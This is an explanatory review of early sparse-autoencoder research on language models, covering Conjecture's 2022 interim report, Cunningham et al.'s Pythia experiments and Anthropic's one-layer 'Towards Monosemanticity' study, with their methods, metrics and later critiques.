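# Sparse autoencoders for language models: the 2022 interim report, Cunningham et al. and "Towards Monosemanticity"

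## What is a sparse autoencoder, and did it recover known features in 2022?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few recurring pieces, and researchers hope that a person can say what each piece stands for. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words). At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector, and the model uses these vectors to predict the next token. Nobody chose what the individual numbers mean, and it is usually hard to tell by looking at them.

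Three works applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models between December 2022 and October 2023. The first was an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey followed with a fuller paper, and the AI company Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity". The interim report matters mostly for one experiment, in which Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made artificial data by combining known directions and checked whether an SAE could recover them.

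### Why neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the obvious units to study in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models. They sit in the MLP layers, and each is one coordinate of its layer's activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes a model harder to interpret than if every neuron were monosemantic, or responded to only one thing, because we could then examine the neurons one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) observed that monosemantic neurons seem rare in large language models.

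Their proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more things than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space with $n$ dimensions can fit only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number it can fit at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A "ground-truth feature" is a direction that an experimenter put into the data, or that researchers suppose a real model uses. "Feature" alone means a direction that an SAE has learned. Most of the debate is about whether features match ground-truth features.

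Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a very small network. They trained it to compress five ground-truth features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

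The pentagon shows why sparsity (each ground-truth feature being absent most of the time) matters. If only one of the five features is active, the vector lies on one of five rays, and anyone who knows the rays can tell which feature it is. If two features that are not neighbours are active at full strength, their directions are 144 degrees apart, and their sum lies exactly on the ray of the feature between them, with length 0.62. That vector is identical to the one produced by the middle feature alone at strength 0.62. Sparsity makes such collisions rare, though still possible, and makes a single active feature the better guess.

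Compressed sensing is the general mathematical version of this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical theorem that a list of $m$ numbers, at most $k$ of them non-zero, can be stored in on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions and recovered exactly. The recovery method picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed vector.

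The theorem assumes that the directions are already known. For a language model they aren't, so they have to be learned from the data too. Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, an approach Anthropic later rejected; change models just enough to make the directions easier to find; or find the directions in an ordinary model after training. The third doesn't affect the model's performance, but they expected it to take a huge amount of computation for large models, with no easy way to know how many directions to look for.

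Sparse coding, the technique for finding these features, came from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) described small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns. They minimised the squared error of the rebuilt patch plus a penalty on how widely the activity spread over the patterns. One of the penalties they tried was the absolute value of the activity. The learned patterns looked like the small oriented edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In a test similar to the later one in the interim report, they composed artificial images from known parts, and the algorithm recovered the parts. Their method allowed more patterns than input dimensions, a case that *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined in detail.

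### How the autoencoder works

Olshausen and Field solved a separate optimisation problem for every image to find out how strongly each pattern was present. An SAE replaces that with a single pass through a network, which makes it cheap enough for millions of activations. The version in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* takes an activation $x$, a list of $h$ numbers, and computes

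$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dc.$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. The matrix $W_e$ has $J$ rows, one per feature, and each row measures how far $x$ points in some direction. The bias $b_e$ shifts each measurement up or down, and the ReLU function turns negative results into zero. A negative bias therefore acts as a threshold, filtering out small responses caused by overlap between the directions. The output $c$ is a list of $J$ feature strengths.

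The right-hand formula is the decoder. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary, and the decoder adds them up in proportion to their strengths to get $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts $W_e$, $b_e$ and $D$ to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{h}\lVert x - Dc\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j}|c_j|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total strength of all features multiplied by the coefficient $\alpha$. This penalty pushes weak features toward zero as hard as strong ones, so features that contribute little switch off. A penalty on squared strengths would barely push the weak ones. The columns of $D$ must all have length 1. Otherwise training could make every column ten times longer and every strength ten times smaller, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty by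 90% without making anything sparser.

$L$ does not reward finding ground-truth features, so an SAE could in principle reconstruct its inputs accurately and sparsely from the wrong directions. The 2022 interim report says that its authors and some colleagues thought this might happen.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution, because the compressed-sensing theorem relies on an optimisation for each vector, while an encoder has only one matrix and a threshold, which makes it less able to recover features. Garg and colleagues proved that when features must be recovered linearly, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of $k$, the number of ground-truth features active at once. The classical theorem needs only growth proportional to $k$. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear method doesn't help much.

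### The test on artificial data

For the test, Conjecture's team drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as ground-truth features, twice as many as there were dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of five features on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To make the data more like language, the team gave the features unequal frequencies, which fell exponentially from the first feature to the last.

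They also wanted some ground-truth features to tend to appear together, but their method didn't achieve this. They drew one sample from a correlated distribution and turned it into a fixed list of probabilities, after which each feature switched on or off independently. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the post, and they conceded the point in reply.

This matters because correlation is one of the things that cause problems for SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a much larger test on artificial data, stronger correlations improved reconstruction but made the learned features slightly worse at detecting individual ground-truth features. The proposed explanation is that SAEs merge ground-truth features that occur together into one learned direction.

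To score recovery the team used mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. With $G$ ground-truth directions $F_g$ and learned directions $D_j$,

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(D_j, F_g).$$

The score is computed by matching each ground-truth feature to the learned feature that points most nearly the same way, then averaging the similarities of these pairs. It doesn't depend on the order in which the SAE stores its features, and the numbers of learned and ground-truth features can differ.

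The score doesn't penalize extra directions, though. A dictionary with all 512 ground-truth directions and 3,000 useless ones would get a perfect 1. So would a dictionary with ten copies of each true direction, a weakness the interim report acknowledged. Later benchmarks match learned features to true ones one to one, so each learned feature can count only once. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes such a score, along with a separate check on whether a feature fires on the right inputs.

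The experiment succeeded by its own measure, MMCS. With a dictionary of exactly 512 features, MMCS was high for any $\alpha$ between about 0.03 and 0.3. Too many features fired below that range, and too few above it. Dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of features recovered the ground-truth features almost completely, though recovery declined slowly as the dictionary grew. Larger dictionaries also seemed to need a larger $\alpha$.

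Nobody can compute MMCS against the true features of a real model, because those features are unknown. The interim report therefore proposed three indirect ways to choose $\alpha$ and $J$, and tested them first on the artificial data.

- Look for dead features, meaning features that stopped firing altogether. These almost never appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true number or the penalty was too high. The largest dictionary with none, at the highest penalty that still produced none, had exactly the right size and an $\alpha$ of 0.177.
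- Look for "loss stickiness". Reconstruction error alone is no guide, because a tiny penalty gives excellent reconstruction and poor recovery. But as $\alpha$ rose, both parts of the loss went through a flat stretch, and recovery was good where the flat stretches coincided.
- Compare dictionaries of different sizes with each other. The reasoning was that there are many ways to be wrong and one way to be right, so two dictionaries that both contain the truth should agree.

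Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can fail to show that one is too small. The interim report noted that an undersized dictionary might learn only the most common ground-truth features. It would then agree very well with every larger dictionary while missing most of the features.

The recovery result shows that the plain method can find the right directions when the data really are sparse sums of fixed directions, which was not obvious beforehand. However, the test conditions were easy, since two directions per dimension is very little superposition. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 per dimension with realistic frequencies in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four newer SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

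The penalty also has to be set more carefully than a tenfold range of workable values suggests. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE learns incorrect features if the wrong number of features fire per input, and most commonly used SAEs let too few fire.

### The language model and the figure of 100,000

Conjecture's team then studied a real language model, a transformer with 31 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia text. It had six layers, although "Towards Monosemanticity" later described it as a one-layer model. They trained SAEs on its MLP activations, which have 1,024 dimensions, compared with 256 for the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

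None of the three indirect methods gave a clear answer. Dead features never appeared, even in a dictionary of 102,400 features. The loss fell sharply at about 1,024 features and was flat around 32,000, but it lacked the peaks that marked the right setting in the artificial data. The drop at 1,024 may mean very little, since a dictionary as wide as the layer can nearly copy it neuron by neuron.

Dictionaries of different sizes also matched poorly, with an MMCS that never rose above about 0.4. If the directions were random, the best match among 100,000 of them in 1,024 dimensions would score roughly 0.14. The dictionaries therefore had something in common, but far too little to suggest that they all captured the same underlying set of features.

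The 2022 interim report tentatively estimated, with heavy caveats, that the model might have more than 100,000 ground-truth features, or over 400 for each dimension of the residual stream. It based this estimate on the absence of dead features. The report noted that, if the estimate was right, extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training the model.

Theory doesn't rule out that many features. In the bounds of Garg and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features stored, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 features requires less than twice as many dimensions, provided few features are active at once. But the evidence for the number was an absence of dead features, which had other possible explanations. The interim report's list of these included SAEs that had not finished training, noise in the activations, and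 the possibility that real models have no single fixed direction for each concept.

In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published *Minor sparse coding update*, in which they attributed the earlier mismatch between the plots for artificial data and the language model to severely undertrained SAEs. They used a tiny language model, still with six layers but with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional MLP activations. They also made the artificial data harder, with eight ground-truth features per dimension instead of two. The plots for the artificial data and the language model now looked much more alike. They dropped loss stickiness as a method. Their new estimate, again very tentative, was 512 to 1,024 features in the layer, or 8 to 16 per MLP dimension, whereas the earlier estimate works out to 100 per MLP dimension.

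They also started to look at the features. In a random sample of 31, one fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on commas after numbers, and another on Greek letters. The team estimated that about 600 features in the layer were easy to label, but the sample was mixed. Six of the 31 have "polysemantic" in their labels, several with a question mark, and others join things with no visible connection, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". The slides include no comparison with neurons or with random directions, which Sharkey and colleagues listed as a next step. Without that comparison, nobody could say whether the SAE had improved on the neurons.

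Sharkey later wrote a retrospective under Conjecture's report, saying he was reasonably happy with the report overall and guessing that it had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He still strongly suspected that the SAEs on the language model were undertrained. He regretted publishing a specific number of features, because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings. He also called it "pretty silly" to have divided the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary.

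Because the loss divides $\alpha$ by $J$, doubling the dictionary size halves the penalty on each unit of feature strength. To keep the same penalty in a dictionary eight times larger, the good range of $\alpha$ would have to move from 0.03–0.3 to 0.24–2.4, so at least part of the puzzling need for larger $\alpha$ in larger dictionaries came from the formula. The division also makes the figure of 100,000 even less reliable. At a given $\alpha$, the penalty in the largest dictionary was a hundred times weaker than in one of 1,024 features, and the penalty is what eliminates surplus features. Short training and a weak penalty would both leave surplus features in the dictionary, whatever the model contained.

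### Features that come out too weak

The retrospective raises another problem, and this one belongs to the method itself. The L1 penalty charges for strength, so an SAE does best by reporting every feature as somewhat weaker than it is. A commenter gave the simplest possible case. Suppose an SAE with one feature has to rebuild the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus its own output $x$:

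$$(2-x)^2 + x.$$

The loss $(2-x)^2 + x$ is 2 at the right answer, $x = 2$. Setting its derivative, $-2(2-x)+1$, to zero gives $x = 1.5$, where the loss is only 1.75, so even perfect training leads to the wrong answer. With a true strength $a$ and a penalty of $\lambda x$, the best output is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore weakens features by a fixed $\lambda/2$ and removes any weaker than that.

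In the artificial-data test, the undershooting should have been modest. When a feature fires alone in the dictionary of 512, its strength comes out too low by $\alpha/4$. That is 0.0075 at the bottom of the good range for $\alpha$ and 0.075 at the top, compared with an average strength of 0.5. The recovery score could not have shown this, because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores strength. Sharkey mentioned that people had seen the undershooting in practice.

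In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use one part of the encoder to decide whether a feature is present and another to estimate its strength, so that encouraging sparsity no longer makes the estimate less accurate.

Removing the penalty does not remove all shrinkage, because overlap between directions also causes it. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with three ground-truth features in two dimensions. Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The opposed pair mostly cancels, the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. A better encoder couldn't recover the two opposed strengths,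 because the activation contains only their difference. For a simplified SAE with no L1 penalty and no biases, Cui and colleagues could prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two ground-truth features are almost never active at once.

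## What did Cunningham et al. find in the Pythia models?

A new group made the comparison with neurons that Sharkey and colleagues had listed as a next step, but first repeated the earlier experiments. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs (Logan Smith in some publications) wrote their own, reproduced the artificial-data result and put the code on GitHub.

A couple of weeks later they moved on to a language model, a transformer with six layers and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. Cunningham and Riggs reported in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) that they trained SAEs of several sizes on it and looked for each feature's closest match in a larger dictionary. The interim report had only averaged such matches, but plotting them individually showed two groups. Some features had a nearly identical partner, with a cosine similarity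 above 0.9, while the rest matched no better than random directions would. Larger dictionaries contained more of the repeatable features, but the number of unmatched ones grew faster. A low average like the one in the interim report can therefore occur even when some features are found repeatedly.

They also noticed the distortion caused by dividing the penalty by dictionary size, and stopped dividing it. Many features seemed to have clear themes, but Cunningham and Riggs avoided claiming much until they had compared the features with neurons and with older methods. For that comparison, they needed a commercial language model to label hundreds of features at about 20 cents a query, so they asked readers for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI later gave the project free credits.

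Robert Huben and Aidan Ewart joined them, Sharkey supervised, and the paper came out in September 2023. The 2024 conference version lists Huben first and Cunningham second, so some later work cites the paper as "Huben et al."

### How independent was Anthropic?

Anthropic was already training SAEs when the interim report appeared. Tristan Hume, who led an early version of Anthropic's project, commented under the report that his team had been working on "very similar things". The team had tried artificial data and one-layer networks trained on images of handwritten digits, but had not looked at dead features, loss stickiness or agreement with a larger dictionary. Hume welcomed those ideas.

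There was contact from the start, though. Conjecture's team thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on the interim report, and Bricken then replicated its artificial-data result at Anthropic. He also had his own route to the method, which he traces in the introduction to his dissertation, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), to research on how the brain represents images. He had been a visiting researcher at Berkeley with Bruno Olshausen, whose 1996 work started that line of research.

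*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the interim reports as independent investigations prompted by *Toy Models of Superposition*. It credits Sharkey and his co-authors with concentrating on SAEs at a time when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. By autumn 2023, Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had given feedback on a draft of the Cunningham paper, and Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Ewart had commented on a draft of Anthropic's. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), Huben wrote that both teams had followed the interim report's lead, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic.

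So the two groups did not make their discoveries independently. Both took the problem, and dictionary learning as a possible solution, from the same Anthropic paper, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much Conjecture's result influenced Anthropic's decision to focus on SAEs. But the teams used different language models, layers and code, so where their findings agree, each replicates the other. Agreement can't expose a flaw they shared, though, and both teams used an L1 penalty and relied on language models to judge whether features made sense.

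### The setup

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Pythia-70M has 70 million parameters, six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Pythia-410M has 410 million parameters, 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. Cunningham et al. trained most of their SAEs on the residual stream because the method worked less well on MLP layers.

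Cunningham et al. shared weights between the encoder and decoder, so the same direction both detects a feature and rebuilds it. This halves the memory needed and leaves only one direction per feature to interpret. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, though it did somewhat on MLP layers. Each SAE was trained on 5 to 50 million activations, in under an hour on a single GPU. The 2022 report had raised the concern that extracting features might take more compute than training the language model, but at this scale it took far less.

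### How they scored a feature

Reading thousands of features by hand would take too long and tempt researchers to pick the good ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons earlier that year. For each feature, it works as follows.

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record how strongly the feature fires on every token, and rescale the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
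2. Pick the 20 fragments where the feature fires most strongly. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the numbers, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give only that description to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the feature's strength on each token of ten new fragments, five from the top 20 and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the autointerpretability score.

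A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score near 0 means the description was useless. The procedure skips any feature that fires in fewer than 20 of the fragments, so the rarest features never get a score.

These are the scores of the first five features in the dictionary for layer 1 of Pythia-70M. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so these five were not chosen for their scores.

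| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31, so the features are far from a clean list of concepts. The feature with the best score has a description that joins two unrelated things, the number 5 and personal names. A description scores highly if it predicts the feature well, and it can do that for a polysemantic feature by mentioning both meanings. So the score measures how explainable a feature is, which overlaps with monosemanticity but isn't the same.

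### What the features beat

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 SAE features in each layer with 150 directions from each of four alternatives:

- the coordinates of the residual stream, standing in for neurons;
- random directions;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions at right angles to each other along which the activations vary most;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose strengths are as far as possible from a bell curve.

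SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. Their lead shrank in later layers, until they were about level with ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead of the alternatives in layer 5, the last. The method may work less well in late layers. The scoring may also underrate late features, because they are often easiest to understand by their effect on the next-token prediction, and the scoring gave GPT-4 only the text on which they fired.

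The comparison with neurons is weaker than it sounds because the residual stream has no neurons. The comparison used its coordinates instead, and the paper gives little reason to expect those to be interpretable. They turned out to be no more interpretable than random directions, so outscoring them adds little to outscoring random directions. The proper comparison is in an appendix on MLP layers, where many SAE features scored higher than real neurons, although many others were dead.

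ICA was the strongest competitor, but it was fitted on only about 4 million residual-stream activations because the available software was slow. In a discussion under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions* (2023), the team's summary of the paper, one team member said this was 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs had. He doubted that more data would help much, since ICA can't find more directions than there are dimensions, but he said it might do better.

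The team ruled out two other explanations for the SAE features' higher scores. Half of the scoring fragments were ones where the feature fired strongly, which might have made prediction too easy. When the team used only random fragments, all scores fell, but SAE features still scored higher, especially in early layers. An SAE feature also has a threshold and is usually off, whereas a PCA direction is "on" for half of all possible activations. The team therefore allowed only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions to be active at once, to match the SAE, but this explained only a small part of the difference.

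In a further check, dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The scores show that sparse directions are easier to describe than the alternatives, but they don't show that the model was using superposition, because the features were about as readable when they didn't outnumber the dimensions.

### Swapping features between sentences

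A feature can be easy to describe and still play no part in what the model does. To test for this, Cunningham and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". If "Vanessa" replaces "Bob" in the first sentence, the model should continue with "Vanessa". They asked how many features have to change to turn one answer into the other.

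They ran Pythia-410M on the Vanessa version and recorded every feature's strength at every token in layer 11. Then they ran it on the Bob version and edited the residual stream $x_i$ at each token $i$:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j.$$

Here $c_{i,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the Bob version, $\bar{c}_{i,j}$ is its strength in the Vanessa version, $f_j$ is its direction, and $F$ is the set of features to swap. An existing search algorithm ranked the features by how much each swap helped, averaged over 50 examples. The team then swapped more and more features and measured how far the model's predictions still were from those for the Vanessa version.

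Bringing the predictions within a given distance of the target took fewer swaps with SAE features than with PCA directions, and smaller total changes to the residual stream. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not merely from having a learned dictionary.

Even with every SAE feature swapped, however, the predictions never fully matched. The formula leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that remainder still carries information from the Bob version. The gap grew as the penalty increased. PCA has no such remainder, so with enough swaps the predictions match fully. SAE features are therefore the better choice for a small, targeted edit, at least on this one task and compared only with PCA.

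The team also traced how features in one layer cause features in the next. They started from a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that fires inside parentheses and raises the probability of a closing parenthesis. They took 20 passages where it fired strongly, ablated each feature of the previous layer in turn, and noted which ablations weakened it most. They repeated this backwards through the layers to build a tree of features for the various situations in which a parenthesis might be about to close. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows that a last-layer feature can have a clear function even though scores in that layer were poor. They also tried to find connections from the weights alone, without running the model on text, but found nothing meaningful.

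### What the SAEs missed

When Cunningham et al. replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so this is a large drop in performance. They acknowledge in their summary that they did not find all the features. They hoped the method would be a step towards a complete list of a model's features, which people could use to guarantee that the model would not do something dangerous, such as deceive them, but a list that leaves out this much can't support that guarantee.

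MLP layers were harder still, except for the early ones. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features fired often enough to be scored, leaving fewer usable features than neurons. Many features died even without a sparsity penalty, so the penalty alone can't have been the cause. On the residual stream, by contrast, dictionaries could grow to at least four times the number of dimensions before features began to die.

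The third limit concerns the interim report's hope of finding the right penalty without knowing the true features. As Cunningham et al. raised the penalty, fewer features fired and reconstruction got steadily worse, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. If they are right, the features in a dictionary depend partly on the experimenter's settings.

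### Were the baselines strong enough?

Random directions are an easy opponent, because nothing about them has been fitted to the model. Korznikov and colleagues built harder ones by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. They used the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. Their best-performing baseline had a normal encoder, but each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. (This is the accuracy with which a language model guesses whether a feature fires on a passage, so guessing at random would score 0.5, and the numbers aren't comparable with the 2023 correlations.)

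The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the baseline is much less random than its description suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting position can still turn by 37 degrees. If it starts at right angles to a target, that turn can bring it to a similarity of 0.6 with the target, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which is the only thing interpretability scores depend on.

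When Korznikov's team froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This agrees with the 2023 finding that random directions make worse detectors than trained ones. The SAEs in the Pythia study also shared weights between encoder and decoder, so neither could be frozen while the other was trained. The 2023 ranking still holds, but the features' interpretability does not show that they are the directions the model uses, since features whose decoder directions could not move far from random ones were almost as interpretable.

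The same baseline also did as well as trained SAEs (0.73 against 0.72) at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. This weakens the indirect-object result as evidence that SAEs find a model's real parts. It doesn't overturn the result itself, because the editing test measures whether an edit works cleanly, while the 2023 test measured the number of swaps needed.

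Cunningham and colleagues cited the interim report as evidence that an SAE can recover the features that generated its data. Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 study included a much harder test of this, using artificial data. The best of the four designs tested was TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. It found only 43% of the ground-truth features, and the other three found under a tenth. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common, yet all four designs explained 71% of the variation in the data. The test did not include the plain L1 design of 2023, and nobody knows how many ground-truth features Pythia has per dimension, if it has any. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

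Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features improve probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that reads them should depend less on good training data than one that reads raw activations. The researchers tried four situations where ordinary probes struggle: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

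Kantamneni and colleagues found that when people already know which concept they are looking for and can train a probe for it, using an SAE as well brings no reliable gain. This doesn't contradict the 2023 paper's measurements, but it shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The paper's indirect-object test compared SAEs only with PCA, and neither method uses information about the task. A probe does, because someone has to name the concept and label examples of it. An SAE can still find features that nobody thought to look for.

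## What did Anthropic find in a one-layer model?

In the Pythia study, sparse autoencoders worked least well on MLP layers, where many features died. Anthropic also decomposed an MLP layer, but in a far smaller model, a transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Huben estimated in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that it has about 200,000 parameters outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. The two Pythia models have 19 million and 300 million such parameters.

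Bricken and colleagues described the one-layer model as, in some sense, the simplest language model they profoundly didn't understand. They expected a small model to have fewer ground-truth features, so a dictionary they had enough compute to train many times might contain most of them. They could also train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more text than its size called for, which they hoped would make its representations cleaner.

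The biggest advantage of a one-layer model is that an MLP feature affects the next-token prediction almost directly. Multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that come after it gives a good approximation of which tokens the feature makes more or less likely. The drawback, which Bricken and colleagues acknowledged, is that features are more likely to be simple directions here than in a deeper model, because everything after the MLP layer is nearly linear. They pointed to the Pythia results as evidence that the method also works in deeper models.

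### Why not train a model without superposition?

Anthropic had first tried to build models without superposition, expecting them to perform worse but be easy to interpret. Many neurons were still polysemantic, even in models trained so that only one neuron fires at a time, which rules out superposition.

To see why, suppose four ground-truth features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is always followed by its own token. The toy model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Like language models, it is trained on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token.

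- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise. The average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic. But with squared error instead of cross-entropy, the two solutions have the same loss, exactly 1/2. SAEs are trained with squared error, so training doesn't push them to merge unrelated features in the same way.

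The team also tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred SAEs, partly for their speed and partly because they worried that the classic algorithms were too powerful. Those algorithms might recover features that the language model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition. On this view, it is an advantage that the encoder is weaker than proper compressed sensing.

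### Training the dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They used 8 billion activations without repeating any. They found that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia, 6 and 24 layers | Their own, 1 layer |
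| Activations | Mainly residual stream | MLP layer |
| Training set for the SAE | 5–50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Shared | Separate |
| Bias | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Dead features | Left alone | Resampled during training |

Separate encoder and decoder weights let an SAE detect a feature along one direction and rebuild it along another, which helps when features overlap. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their decoder directions are very similar, but their encoder directions are further apart, which reduces false activations between them. This is compatible with what Cunningham et al. had noticed on MLP layers, where separate weights left more live features.

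The team used resampling to revive dead features. Four times during the first tenth of training, they reset every feature that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They set each one's direction to match an activation chosen at random, with the odds weighted heavily towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They also gave each one small encoder weights, so that it would fire only weakly at first and disturb the other features as little as possible.

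At the end of training, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. That left 3,636 features, about seven times the number of neurons, which is a large improvement on the results for the Pythia MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues reported that resampling dead features worked better than leaving them alone, but it is hard to say what caused the improvement because they did not test all their changes separately and also had at least 160 times as much data.

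### The Arabic-script feature

To test individual features rigorously, the team needed ones whose meaning a simple program could check. Their main example fires on Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi, Urdu and other languages. For each token, they calculated how much more likely the text was under the hypothesis "this is Arabic script" than in the data as a whole, and compared this with how strongly the feature fired.

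Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Its share of those tokens rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The weak activations matter less, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the prediction is roughly proportional to how strongly it fires. They could still mean that the learned direction is slightly off.

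The feature also misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), which a different Arabic feature fires on. The first feature's strength correlates with the Arabic score at 0.74.

Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. When the team fixed the feature at its highest observed strength while the model continued a list of numbers, the model produced Arabic script. These effects are good evidence that the feature contributes to the model's predictions, because the SAE was trained only on MLP activations, without information about predictions.

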